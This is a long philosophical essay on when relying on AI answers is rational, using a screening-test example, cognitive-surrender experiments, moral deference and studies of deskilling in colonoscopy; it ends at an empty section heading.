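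Burge's argument for the Acceptance Principle starts from the claims that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source and that, other things being equal, we should believe rational sources. He originally claimed that some beliefs people get from others' statements are justified independently of experience. Graham reports that by 2011 Burge had given up that claim but kept the principle.

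Language models cast doubt on the first step of this argument, because they produce intelligible statements but it is doubtful whether they are rational sources. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, accept Burge's extension of the entitlement to the computer proof of the four-colour theorem. Its programmers could say what the computer was doing at each step, and they recognised it as ordinary mathematical reasoning done very fast. Nobody can give such an account of a large language model. Duede and Davey compare such a model to Burge's example of a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. A strong track record would give people good evidence for what the genius says, but not the default entitlement.

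Opacity can't be the whole explanation, since nobody can trace what happens in the stranger's brain when she talks about Spokane. Burge's broader theory, as Graham explains it, suggests another explanation. An entitlement depends on an ability that is reliable in normal conditions, roughly those in which the ability developed. The ability to understand speech developed among people, through both evolution and learning, so a chatbot's fluent sentences are arguably outside its normal conditions.

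On this theory, people keep their entitlement if they don't notice that conditions have stopped being normal. A listener may reasonably believe a habitual liar if nothing gives the liar away. So if Ben picked up a leaflet at the clinic and had no hint that a chatbot had written it, he could be entitled to believe it. Once he knows a chatbot wrote it, he has a reason to think that conditions aren't normal. He would then need evidence about the system, which a reductionist would also require. The chatbot's known mistakes would be a further reason for doubt. The dispute matters more for a child who has talked to chatbots since learning to speak and has never heard that they make mistakes.

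### Shaw and Nave's three experiments

People often accept AI answers with little scrutiny, and Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tried to measure how much this affects them. They used reworded versions of seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. When asked what the ball costs, most people first think of ten cents. The right answer is five cents, because if the ball cost ten, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

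Some participants could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Instructions hidden from participants made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time. Participants always typed in the final answer themselves.

In the first experiment, run in a laboratory, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot. The second group consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow a wrong answer, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. Confidence averaged 65.3% among those who worked alone and 77.0% among those with the chatbot. It did not fall significantly when people received more wrong answers.

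In the second experiment, 485 people could use the chatbot for all but one puzzle, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The third experiment had the same design but no time limit. Some of its 450 participants learned immediately whether each answer was right, and earned 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each one that was.

| Group | Correct without AI | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong | Correct overall with AI |
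|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 51.3% |
| Second, no time limit | 46.9% | – | – | 51.9% |
| Second, 30 seconds | 32.6% | – | – | 38.9% |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 49.6% |
| Third, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 63.3% |

The columns for AI include puzzles on which people chose not to consult it, and the 51.3% is the midpoint of the two figures before it. For the second experiment, Shaw and Nave report separate figures for right and wrong AI answers only for groups based on how often people used the chatbot. Those who used it at least twice and had 30 seconds solved 71.3% of puzzles when it was right, much better than people with unlimited time did alone. When it was wrong, they solved only 12.1%.

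Pay and feedback made people better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback, and followed slightly more of the right ones (92.2% compared with 87.6%). Because Shaw and Nave combined pay with feedback, it is unclear which had the larger effect. The group with pay and feedback also did much better without AI, so some of the effect probably came from people thinking harder.

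The three experiments and a small online repeat of the first included 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. Across all of them, the odds of a correct answer were about 16 times higher when the chatbot was right. But these puzzles are unusual. Shaw told Dolan that the experiments show the effect clearly but don't cover all the ways people use AI in everyday life.

### Offloading or surrender?

Shaw and Nave distinguish cognitive surrender from cognitive offloading, in which people hand a limited task to a tool as part of their own reasoning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) illustrates offloading with a student who uses a calculator for the arithmetic but still decides how to solve the problem. A student who surrenders adopts the AI's whole solution with minimal scrutiny.

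To measure how often each happened, Shaw and Nave looked at the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. They counted a case as surrender if the person followed the chatbot, and as offloading if the person rejected its answer and gave the right one. Surrender made up 73.2% of cases and offloading 19.7%. In the other 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong. Offloading rose to 37.1% with pay and feedback, and fell to 6.2% with a 30-second limit.

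These scores don't fit the definitions well. Surrender is defined by how much people scrutinise an answer, but the score depends only on which answer they give. Someone who was convinced by the chatbot's explanation after reading it carefully counts as surrendering, while a person who rejected it on a hunch and guessed correctly counts as offloading, despite having delegated nothing to the tool. When the chatbot was right, careful and careless users gave the same answer, so the score leaves those cases out.

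Many people would have given the tempting wrong answer even without the chatbot. In the first experiment, people without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The chatbot's wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, and people consulted it on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was wrong. If those answers affected only people who consulted it, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one in about 27% of those cases (14.3/52.8). People followed the chatbot in about 80% of them, so only around a third of those who followed a wrong answer would otherwise have been right. The rest may have thought of ten cents themselves and then seen the chatbot give the same answer.

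The experiments therefore show that wrong AI answers misled many people, but not how many of them had stopped thinking. To find out, experimenters would need to observe whether people checked the answers, perhaps by recording their working. The third experiment comes closest to testing deliberate adoption, since people who saw the chatbot make mistakes could then rely on it less, and some evidently did. But someone who consulted it on three or four puzzles would have seen only one or two mistakes, which is little evidence of how reliable it was.

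### Was it irrational to follow the chatbot?

"Surrender" sounds like a failure, but access to the chatbot helped people on average in the first experiment, even though half of its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave put the gain from a right answer at 25 percentage points and the loss from a wrong one at 15. If the chatbot is right with probability p, access breaks even when

25p = 15(1 − p), so p = 15/40 = 37.5%

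(The unrounded figures give about 36%.) At 50%, people gained about five points.

This figure also suggests that people weren't following the chatbot blindly. If they had adopted its answers on a random share of the puzzles, they would have broken even when the chatbot was right as often as they were, which was 45.8% of the time. The actual figure is lower, so people must have been somewhat selective, either by rejecting more wrong answers than right ones or by asking for help with puzzles they would have got wrong.

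But the break-even figure is a group average. Someone who could solve 95% of the puzzles alone would do worse by adopting the chatbot's answers unless it was right more than 95% of the time. The figure is also low because the puzzles trick people into mistakes. On questions that people usually get right, a system that was wrong half the time would do much more harm. Even on these puzzles, the advantage disappeared when people received pay and feedback. They got 64.2% right alone and 63.3% with the chatbot, and the same calculation gives a break-even point of about 53%. This comparison is rough because each person in that experiment solved only one puzzle alone, but it suggests that motivated people had little to gain from a chatbot that was right half the time.

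Whether it was rational to follow the chatbot also depends on what people knew. In the first two experiments, nobody told them when it was wrong. If they had found in ordinary use that ChatGPT mostly gets such questions right, they had some evidence for its answers, which the experimenters had secretly made misleading. An evidentialist could therefore defend many of the people who followed it. The defence is weaker for those who could have checked the answer in seconds, for example by adding ten cents to $1.10.

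The confidence ratings are better evidence of irrationality. Following the chatbot makes sense whenever it is more likely to be right than the person is, which is a low standard on puzzles that most people get wrong. Being 80% confident in an answer makes sense only if such answers are right about 80% of the time. In the third experiment, people with the chatbot were 82.2% confident on average, and their confidence didn't differ significantly depending on whether the chatbot was right. But they answered 74.4% of the puzzles correctly when it was right and only 37.7% when it was wrong.

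AI wasn't the main cause of this overconfidence. On the puzzle that people solved without the chatbot, they were 77.5% confident and about 53% were right, a gap of about 25 points. With the chatbot, the gap was about 26 points. In the first experiment it rose more, from about 20 points without the chatbot to about 26 with it. People who thought the chatbot was nearly always right would naturally be sure of its answers, so one could defend their confidence in the same way as their following its answers, but that defence doesn't work for people who had just seen it make mistakes.

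*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) also reports that AI advice made people less willing to suspend judgement, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. The AI in that study was designed to be almost always wrong, so it is unclear whether the effect would be as large with a system that was usually right. With such a system, giving an answer would often be better than saying "I don't know".

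Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". When a system is statistically better than a person, for example at assessing risks, they think deferring to it may even be the best choice. They are more concerned that people may not know when or why they have deferred. Someone who doesn't know this is no longer adopting answers deliberately, and would be vulnerable if the system got worse.

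### Making people decide for themselves

Designers can try to prevent absorption with "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt people before they accept an AI's advice. A program might make users give their own answer first, wait before they respond, or go through a checklist. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes an experiment in which Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested these methods on 200 people. When the simulated AI gave wrong advice, people did better with forcing functions than with explanations. But participants disliked the forcing functions, and those who benefited most were already inclined to think things through.

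Other results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing functions made people rely on automation even more, and mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors. In the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues, the AI's reasoning still swayed people who had decided first.

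People whose own answer is worth something benefit from answering before they read the system's answer, because they can then see where they disagree with it and should look hardest for errors. A user who reads the system's answer first may never find out that they would have disagreed.

Ben's own guess at the probability is of very little use. But before he asks, he could decide, without any probability theory, how small his chance of being ill would have to be for him to skip the follow-up examination. If he would skip it only below 1%, he should have it at 9%, and also at the correct figure if he had symptoms. If he waits to decide until he has read "only about 9%", he may be swayed by the word "only".

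Changing people's circumstances may also help. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software engineering students who faced deadlines, unfamiliar tools and an expectation that they would use AI. Those who felt unprepared left decisions to the AI, which made them depend on it more. After the course team relaxed the deadlines and added a lecture and a lab on working with AI, some students went back to making the decisions themselves, while others had never stopped. The study relies on students' own accounts, and it can't separate the effect of the extra time from that of the teaching. But it fits Shaw and Nave's result that people under time pressure rejected fewer wrong answers and replaced them with right ones less often. A company that wants its staff to check AI output probably has to give them time to do it.

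### Responsibility for adopted errors

Suppose Ben tells a colleague who has also tested positive that the chance of illness is only 9%. The colleague, who had symptoms, skips the follow-up examination and turns out to be ill. Can Ben say the mistake was the AI's?

Gubka, Mindt and Schneider (2025) argue in *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* that people who outsource part of their research to AI are no less responsible for mistakes in the final product, though they may sometimes share this responsibility with those who designed, marketed and sold the technology. The paper is about researchers who use AI to enhance their own abilities, but the argument seems to extend to anyone who passes on a conclusion as their own. Otherwise people could avoid responsibility for an error just by not checking for it.

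Someone who absorbed the answer by default might reply that they never decided to believe it. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, takes this worry seriously, since it is doubtful whether people are responsible for beliefs formed under influences beyond their control. He discusses Claire, who grew up believing that white people are superior and later learns that science doesn't support this. She is free to change her mind, but doing so becomes harder if AI keeps showing her statistics that link skin colour to success with no explanation of the causes.

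This can make people less blameworthy, but it rarely excuses them completely. Ben may not have chosen to believe the 9%, but he chose to ask the chatbot and to tell his colleague what he took away from it. How much blame he deserves depends on how easily he could have known better, so Ana would deserve more in his place. Either would have a duty to correct the mistake on discovering it, whoever was to blame. The developer would be partly responsible too if it had advertised the chatbot as a replacement for medical advice.

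Ben could have avoided most of the problem by saying, "I asked a chatbot about my own result, and it said 9%." His colleague would then have known that the figure was about Ben and came from a chatbot, and could have asked the clinic whether it applied to someone with symptoms.

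## Knowing that a conclusion is true and understanding why

Suppose Ben has taken every precaution he could, and the clinic has confirmed that the 9% applies to him. He then plausibly knows that his chance of being ill is about 9%. But if a friend asked why the chance is still so low after a positive result on a good test, Ben could only show the friend the AI's reply, whereas Ana could explain the reason herself.

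### Hills's six abilities

The philosopher Alison Hills gave an influential account of this difference, for moral beliefs, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, sets it out as a list of abilities. Let p be a truth and q the reason why it is true. Someone who understands why p believes p, believes that q is why p, and in the right circumstances can:

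1. follow someone else's explanation of why p
2. explain why p in their own words
3. conclude that p, or that probably p, from q
4. draw a similar conclusion, p′, from a similar reason, q′
5. give q as the explanation when told that p
6. give q′ as the explanation when told that p′

In the screening-test case, p is that someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of being ill. The reason, q, is that the illness is very rare, so although only a few in every hundred healthy people test positive, they outnumber the ill people who do by 89 to 9.

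Ana has all six abilities. Ben has the first, up to a point, and perhaps the third, because once he has the 89 and the 9, he only needs to add and divide. If someone asks him to explain the 9%, he will probably repeat the AI's four lines, which might only show that he remembers them. The fourth and sixth abilities are more revealing because they concern new cases.

Suppose Ana and Ben later test positive for a different illness. Of the people who take this test, 20% are ill, and the test comes out positive for 70% of them and for 5% of the others. Ana again counts cases in a group of 1,000 people. Of the 200 who are ill, 140 test positive, and of the 800 who are not, 40 test positive, so her chance of being ill is 140/180, or 78%. Ben remembers the earlier conclusion that most positive results are false alarms. He also sees that this test catches a smaller share of ill people than the last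 one, so he worries even less than before.

He could instead copy the AI's four lines and put in the new figures. That works if the clinic's leaflet gives them in the same form. But if it says that 95% of healthy people test *negative*, Ben may put 95% where the false-positive rate belongs. He would then count 760 healthy people with positive results and get 140/900, or 16%. Ana would notice something was wrong, because it would be strange for a test to come out positive for nearly all healthy people.

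Suppose someone tells them both that the right answer is 78% and asks why it is so much higher than 9%. Ben might say that the second test is better, but most of the difference comes from how common the illness is. The second test is only slightly better, since its positive results have a likelihood ratio of 14 rather than 10. If only 1% of people had the second illness, a positive result would mean a 12% chance of having it, while the first test would give 71% for an illness that 20% of people have.

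Hills compares understanding to know-how, such as knowing how to swim. People usually can't acquire these abilities by taking someone's word for something, and have to develop them through practice. Hlobil similarly claims that nobody can acquire a "taking" on someone's word, though that claim concerns a single inference. An AI system could give Ben ten more tests with different figures and wait for his answers, which would probably improve his understanding more than a better explanation would.

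Philosophers still dispute whether understanding why something is true is just another kind of knowledge. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, calls this one of the most debated issues in the field. Hills thinks a person can know why something is true without having the abilities on Hills's list. Ben seems to be an example, since he could learn from the AI that the figure is low because the illness is rare and still get the second test wrong. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that the list is too narrow for morality because it leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. For example, someone who has been betrayed may well understand what is wrong with betrayal better than they can explain it.

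Morita suggests that whether someone knows something depends on how they came to believe it, while whether they understand it depends on what they have achieved. So one would find out whether Ben knows that the answer is 9% by asking about his source, and whether he understands it by giving him the second test.

### The forgotten proof

Ben's belief may still be rational. Suppose a mathematician carefully checked the proof of a theorem twenty years ago and has used the theorem ever since, but can no longer remember the steps. She still seems justified in believing it. If she weren't, she would have to give up much of what she has learned.

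A mathematician who remembers a theorem but has forgotten its proof no longer has the proof as evidence. This is a problem for evidentialists, who hold that whether a belief is justified depends on the believer's evidence. Philosophers call it the problem of forgotten evidence, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* describes the main attempts to solve it.

Earl Conee and Richard Feldman reply that people in her position still have another kind of evidence, since she has reason to think that she usually forms beliefs for good reasons and that her memory is fairly accurate. Preservationists such as Burge hold instead that memory preserves the justification along with the belief, unless a defeater turns up. *Against overconfidence* (Egeland 2020) argues that the justification has to be accessible to the person, and that the cases people use to support preservationism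 support this view equally well.

The mathematician can be justified on any of these views. On Conee and Feldman's view, she trusts her earlier self much as Ben trusts the AI system. So Ben isn't irrational merely because he can't reproduce the argument.

An engineer who took the same theorem from a textbook never learned the proof, but she can also be justified in believing the theorem, because textbooks are very reliable about established theorems. She and the mathematician may both be unable to write down any of the proof now, but the mathematician could probably work it out again. A post on the forum LessWrong, *ocd proofs forgetting and an eldritch god*, imagines mathematicians saying that they couldn't prove Zorn's lemma, a standard result in set theory, on the spot but could do it in a couple of days. The post adds that they would be using years of training to solve the problem again,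 not just refreshing their memories.

Someone who can't recall the argument without the AI's text on the screen could be in either position. Suppose that a year later Ana and Ben both remember the 9% and remember going through the four lines and finding them convincing, but have forgotten the lines themselves. Ana is remembering a time she actually checked the argument, while Ben is remembering only that he felt convinced, as he would have if he had read the bad argument for 90%.

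Alvin Goldman invented a similar pair of cases, which Sakuragi describes in *Successfully remembering a belief and the problem of forgotten evidence*. Two people hold the same belief from memory and have permanently forgotten their evidence for it, but one had good evidence and the other had bad. If only a person's present state of mind matters, it is hard to see how their beliefs could differ in justification. Their beliefs can differ under what *About Time (and Place and Memory)* calls a historical theory, which makes justification depend directly on the past. In *Forget and Forgive*, Dogramaci asks what purpose is served by evaluating beliefs as justified or unjustified. If one purpose is to identify people whose word is worth taking, it matters a great deal that Ana's check was real, even if she and Ben would now describe their memories in the same words.

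Ana and Ben can find out more by trying to rebuild the argument. Ana will manage it within a few minutes. If Ben gets nowhere, he was probably relying on little more than the system's say-so all along. He still has no reason to give up the 9%, because the system may be very reliable, but he should stop treating "I went through it myself" as extra support.

People also forget reasons for doubt. Suppose the AI had ended its reply with a warning that the 9% holds only for people without symptoms, and a reader with symptoms now remembers the figure but not the warning. This is easy to imagine, because psychologists generally think memory selects and alters information rather than just storing it. Feldman and Matthew McGrath think a forgotten reason for doubt (a "defeater") no longer counts against a belief. Other philosophers find this unacceptable, and it does seem odd that forgetting could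 make a belief better justified. Ana could work out the warning again because she understands the role of the 1% in the argument, but Ben would have to remember it.

### Dead dogma

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that even a true opinion becomes a "dead dogma" if people never discuss it freely. They can still repeat the words, but they lose much of the meaning, and the opinion stops affecting how they feel and act. They also give it up easily, because they don't know how to answer even a weak objection.

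Ben's reaction to the second test is a bit like this. He remembers that positive results don't mean much, but he has forgotten when that is true. Mill made an exception for mathematics, where he thought all the argument was on one side. Even there, Ben would probably understand the 9% better if he had also seen the argument for 90% and learned what was wrong with it. A chatbot can usefully supply objections to almost anything on request, though Mill thought people should hear them from someone who believes them.

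P. D. Magnus cites Mill in *Offloading to AI Means Not Doing Philosophy* (2026), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog. Magnus often starts a paper with a conclusion in mind and finds, after spelling out the argument, that he no longer believes it. So he thinks people who write a prompt and let a language model fill in the details avoid the work of finding out what they think. He doesn't accept that skipping that work is harmless as long as they end up believing the truth.

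Magnus also opposes giving students AI summaries of philosophical texts. He argues that if those were good enough, summaries by people would be too, and nobody would need to read Descartes. But he can't list in advance what a student will gain from the *Meditations*. Even when he has read a text a dozen times, he typically notices something new. A colleague who taught only recent articles objected that these have nothing like the enduring greatness of Descartes. Magnus replied that nobody yet knows which of those articles will last, and that people can find out only by reading them.

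Much of this concerns what philosophers and their students are trying to do. Someone who adopts an AI's position on free will hasn't worked out their own, just as someone who reads the solution to a crossword knows the answers but hasn't solved it. It doesn't follow that either of them believes anything irrationally.

One of Magnus's points does bear on rationality, however. He writes that there are superficially persuasive and logically valid arguments for almost any philosophical position and also for its negation. If so, being convinced by one is very weak evidence that its conclusion is true, as Alexander found with his cranks. A system's track record on free will is also hard to check. So even someone who only wants the truth has good reason not to defer to an AI on such questions. Deferring makes more sense for a question like whether Descartes believed in God, which a reliable summary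 can answer.

### Moral deference

Philosophers have argued most about the need for understanding in the case of morality. Suppose someone wonders whether eating meat is permissible. As Hills points out, nobody objects if they take a friend's word that animals can suffer. It seems odder for them to take the friend's word that eating animals is wrong, without hearing any reasons, and then live by it. But if the friend is right and reliable, the person would apparently gain knowledge by trusting them, so it is puzzling that anything should be wrong with doing so.

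The claim that nobody has moral knowledge does not justify refusing to defer and making up one's own mind, because if it were true, people should stop making moral judgements altogether. Another possible reason for refusing to defer is that moral experts are too hard to identify. Hills replies that one needs only someone who is right about the question at hand, and that general doubts about people's moral judgement apply to one's own as well.

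Her own explanation is that a person who defers lacks moral understanding and so can't do the right thing for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. Hills describes a virtuous person as "her own moral compass", a phrase Altepeter quotes in *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*.

Ben might tell his sister his result only because the AI said he should. Even if telling her were right, he wouldn't be responding to her interest in early treatment or to her wish not to know. He would also be no better prepared if a cousin later asked him to keep a different secret.

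Several philosophers think this is too hard on people who defer. Karen Jones describes Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. She thinks Peter should believe women he knows when they call a man sexist, even if he can't see why. Julia Markovits argues that a patient who takes a medicine because a doctor recommended it does the right thing for the right reason, and that people can act well on moral testimony too. Paulina Sliwa suggests that some of the standard examples seem odd only because the person doesn't know something very basic, such as whether it is wrong to kill innocent people. Their ignorance is troubling, but there is nothing wrong with correcting it by asking someone. Erich Matthew Jones even argues that philosophers should take seriously the idea that testimony is the only foundational source of justification for moral beliefs.

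Robert Howell accepts that testimony can give people moral knowledge but worries about their characters. Someone who learns from a friend that they should help the needy may feel no urge to help, and the belief may stay cut off from their other views. Hills replies that this can also happen to people who "just see" that something is right, and that believing a reliable friend could be a first step towards a better-integrated character.

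Hills concludes that relying on moral testimony is usually less than ideal, but that some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. She also thinks that understanding is a legitimate aim of inquiry, so a person may rationally turn down knowledge in order to work something out themselves.

People often don't have to choose between knowing that a conclusion is true and understanding why. *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, grants that testimony gives knowledge at best, and that understanding matters in ways that mere knowledge does not. But it denies that people would do better, even in understanding, if they disregarded reliable moral testimony. This seems right, and it applies outside morality too. Ben can believe the 9% today and learn the counting method next week, when knowing the answer will help him spot mistakes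 in his working. With the question about his sister, he has a more basic problem, because he has little evidence that the system is reliable about such things.

Understanding therefore has benefits that rational belief alone does not provide. Ben can rationally believe the 9% figure without understanding why it is true, but he will be worse at handling new cases, explaining his belief and working out warnings he has forgotten.

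### What people owe in their own fields

A society in which everyone relied on AI as Ben does might still be in trouble. Angjelin Hila argues this in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, which sets three conditions for what it calls reflective knowledge:

- People understand the basis on which a claim counts as true.
- Where they lack that understanding, they consistently evaluate how reliable their sources are.
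- They have a duty to apply these standards in their domains of competence.

Hila calls the conditions individually necessary and jointly sufficient. But the second applies only where people don't meet the first, so they are easier to read as a main standard, a fallback, and a rule about who has which obligations.

Hila doesn't expect everyone to understand everything. Commuters who cross a bridge rely on structural engineers, who rely on equations that others established. Professionals must meet the highest standard of reasoning in their own work and keep paying attention to the sources they use for everything else. So Ben has no duty to understand probability, though he should ask how reliable the system is. A gynaecologist must understand it, because patients depend on her to tell them what a positive result means.

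It is less clear where a domain of competence ends. The gynaecologist surely doesn't need to be able to repeat the studies that measured the test's sensitivity. Her domain could reasonably extend to whatever her patients count on her to notice, including that the 1% figure doesn't apply to someone with symptoms.

Hila's argument about society then goes roughly as follows. Reliable AI answers give people less reason to learn. If they stop understanding their own fields, they become worse at improving knowledge and catching errors. Once this happens to enough people, a society's beliefs become less justified overall, and the lower standard becomes normal, which puts pressure on everyone else. The AI systems get worse too, because on Hila's view they only pass on what people have already reasoned through.

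The last step is the weakest, because proof checkers have confirmed new proofs by AI models before any human understood them. AI can therefore add to well-founded knowledge, at least in mathematics. *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats reflective control as a distinctly human function, but proof checkers now do part of that work.

Adopting an AI system's answers can be reasonable for each expert and still leave the people who consult them worse off. Suppose doctors answer a yes/no question about a scan correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, and an AI system does so 95% of the time. Any doctor who adopts the system's answer becomes more accurate. But without the system, a patient who asks three doctors and follows the majority gets the right answer 97.2% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). If all three doctors adopt the system's answer, the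 patient gets the right answer only 95% of the time, and asking more doctors who do the same doesn't help.

Patients who see only one doctor are better off, and real doctors' errors are never fully independent, so the overall effect could be good or bad. But the example shows that individually sensible choices can remove a benefit that no one person was responsible for. The doctors could keep most of that benefit by recording their own answers before seeing the system's. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) makes a more general case for variety, citing research in which groups with more diverse ways of thinking did better on complex problems than uniform groups.

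Learning creates a similar problem. Suppose it takes 20 hours to understand a subject well enough to catch the system's mistakes, and each of 1,000 users loses 2 hours to those mistakes. No user has enough reason to learn the subject just to avoid their own losses. But if one person learned it and corrected the mistakes for everyone, 20 hours of work would save 2,000 hours.

So Hila's conclusion can follow from reasonable choices, but it doesn't have to. In the second example, the users need one person who understands, and they could pay someone to do it. A society also loses nothing when people like Ben, who never understood screening tests, replace bad guesses with good answers. It loses justification if too many people who would otherwise have understood a subject no longer do. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI has that effect.

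Hila also considers the more hopeful possibility that, if outsourcing made knowledge stagnate, people would have a new incentive to reason for themselves. But they would first have to notice the stagnation, which is harder when fewer people understand the subject, and training new specialists can take years.

Ben's belief is still just as rational, because his evidence for the 9% figure is no weaker when thousands of other people rely on the same system. The argument applies more strongly to a medical school deciding whether to keep teaching the counting method to students who will always have an AI system at hand. If the system gives the 9% figure for a patient who has symptoms, one of those students may be the only person able to notice the mistake.

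## How reliance changes the ability to reason unaided

Ana can reasonably rely on the AI system partly because she would probably notice if it made a mistake. Suppose she uses it for every calculation for ten years. It is nearly always right, so she checks it less and less, and she never does a calculation herself. She may still think she can rely on it because she would notice its mistakes, even though she has lost the ability to notice them.

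Ana's skill would have decayed. A medical student who has had an AI system at hand since the first lecture might never have formed the skill. Either could also misjudge their own ability and go on believing that they would notice a mistake. Ana could recover the skill by practising and the student could learn it in a course, but they probably won't if they think nothing is wrong.

### How many errors get through

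Suppose that 5% of the system's answers are wrong at first and that Ana catches 60% of the errors. Some years later the system is wrong only 3% of the time, but Ana catches only 20% of its errors. Out of 1,000 answers:

| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 50 | 30 |
| Errors Ana catches | 30 | 6 |
| Errors that get through | 20 | 24 |

The system has improved, but Ana ends up with more false beliefs, because 2.4% of its answers now mislead her instead of 2.0%. In general,

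share of answers that mislead the user = error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

If Ana catches only 20% of errors, the system's error rate has to fall below 2.5% for her to be misled less often than she was at first, since 2.5% × 0.8 = 2.0%. If she caught none, it would have to fall below 2.0%. Someone who used to catch 95% of the errors would at first have been misled by only 0.25% of the answers, so the system would have to make one-twentieth as many errors to compensate for losing the skill completely.

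To decide whether the skill is worth keeping, though, Ana should compare her results with what they would be if she had kept it. With the improved system and her old skill, 12 errors would get through instead of 24.

Ana will also find it hard to notice what has happened. The system makes 40% fewer mistakes than before but misleads her more often. She used to catch 30 errors in 1,000 answers and now catches 6, so if she judges the system by the mistakes she sees, it will seem five times better.

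A falling catch rate doesn't always mean that someone has lost a skill. Suppose 30 of the original 50 errors were easy to spot and 20 were hard, and Ana caught 27 of the easy ones and 3 of the hard ones. If the developer then fixed 20 of the easy errors, Ana would catch 9 of the remaining 10 easy ones and the same 3 hard ones. Her catch rate would drop from 60% to 40% even though her skill hadn't changed.

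The model also leaves out cases where a user wrongly rejects a right answer. If Ana at first replaced 1% of the system's right answers with wrong ones, she would have had 9 or 10 more errors, for a total of about 30. Her later total of 24 errors would then be an improvement, if she had stopped overruling the system. Skilled people sometimes get much less from an AI system than it could give them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which doctors scored 76% on diagnostic cases with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

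### Do experts lose skills they already have?

The best-known evidence of deskilling, the loss of a skill through reliance on a machine, comes from colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and used it only on some days. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

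The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the drop in detection. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remain, and points out that Budzyń and colleagues don't report how long the doctors spent looking as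 they withdrew the camera. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have got used to waiting for the system to mark things rather than lost a skill. Three months is a short time in which to forget something learned over decades. Zhou mentions an experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the picture when they had such a system.

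A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did clearly better with AI, and their performance after they stopped using it was about the same as before they started.

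The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. But their trial could have missed an effect. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes odds 24% lower than before, which would mean a fall from 28% to about 23%. The trial also didn't count polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it would have missed a decline in detecting them.

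Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after their hospital introduced AI. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this "a reassuring signal", though the doctors may have improved for other reasons over the three years, hiding a loss of skill. Sánchez, who doesn't include the Norwegian trial, treats the Polish result as a reason for further research rather than proof.

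It is unclear whether experts lose much skill. All these studies concern spotting things on a screen, which only loosely resembles judging an argument. A doctor could become less watchful during colonoscopies and still reason about test results as well as before.

### Skills that never form

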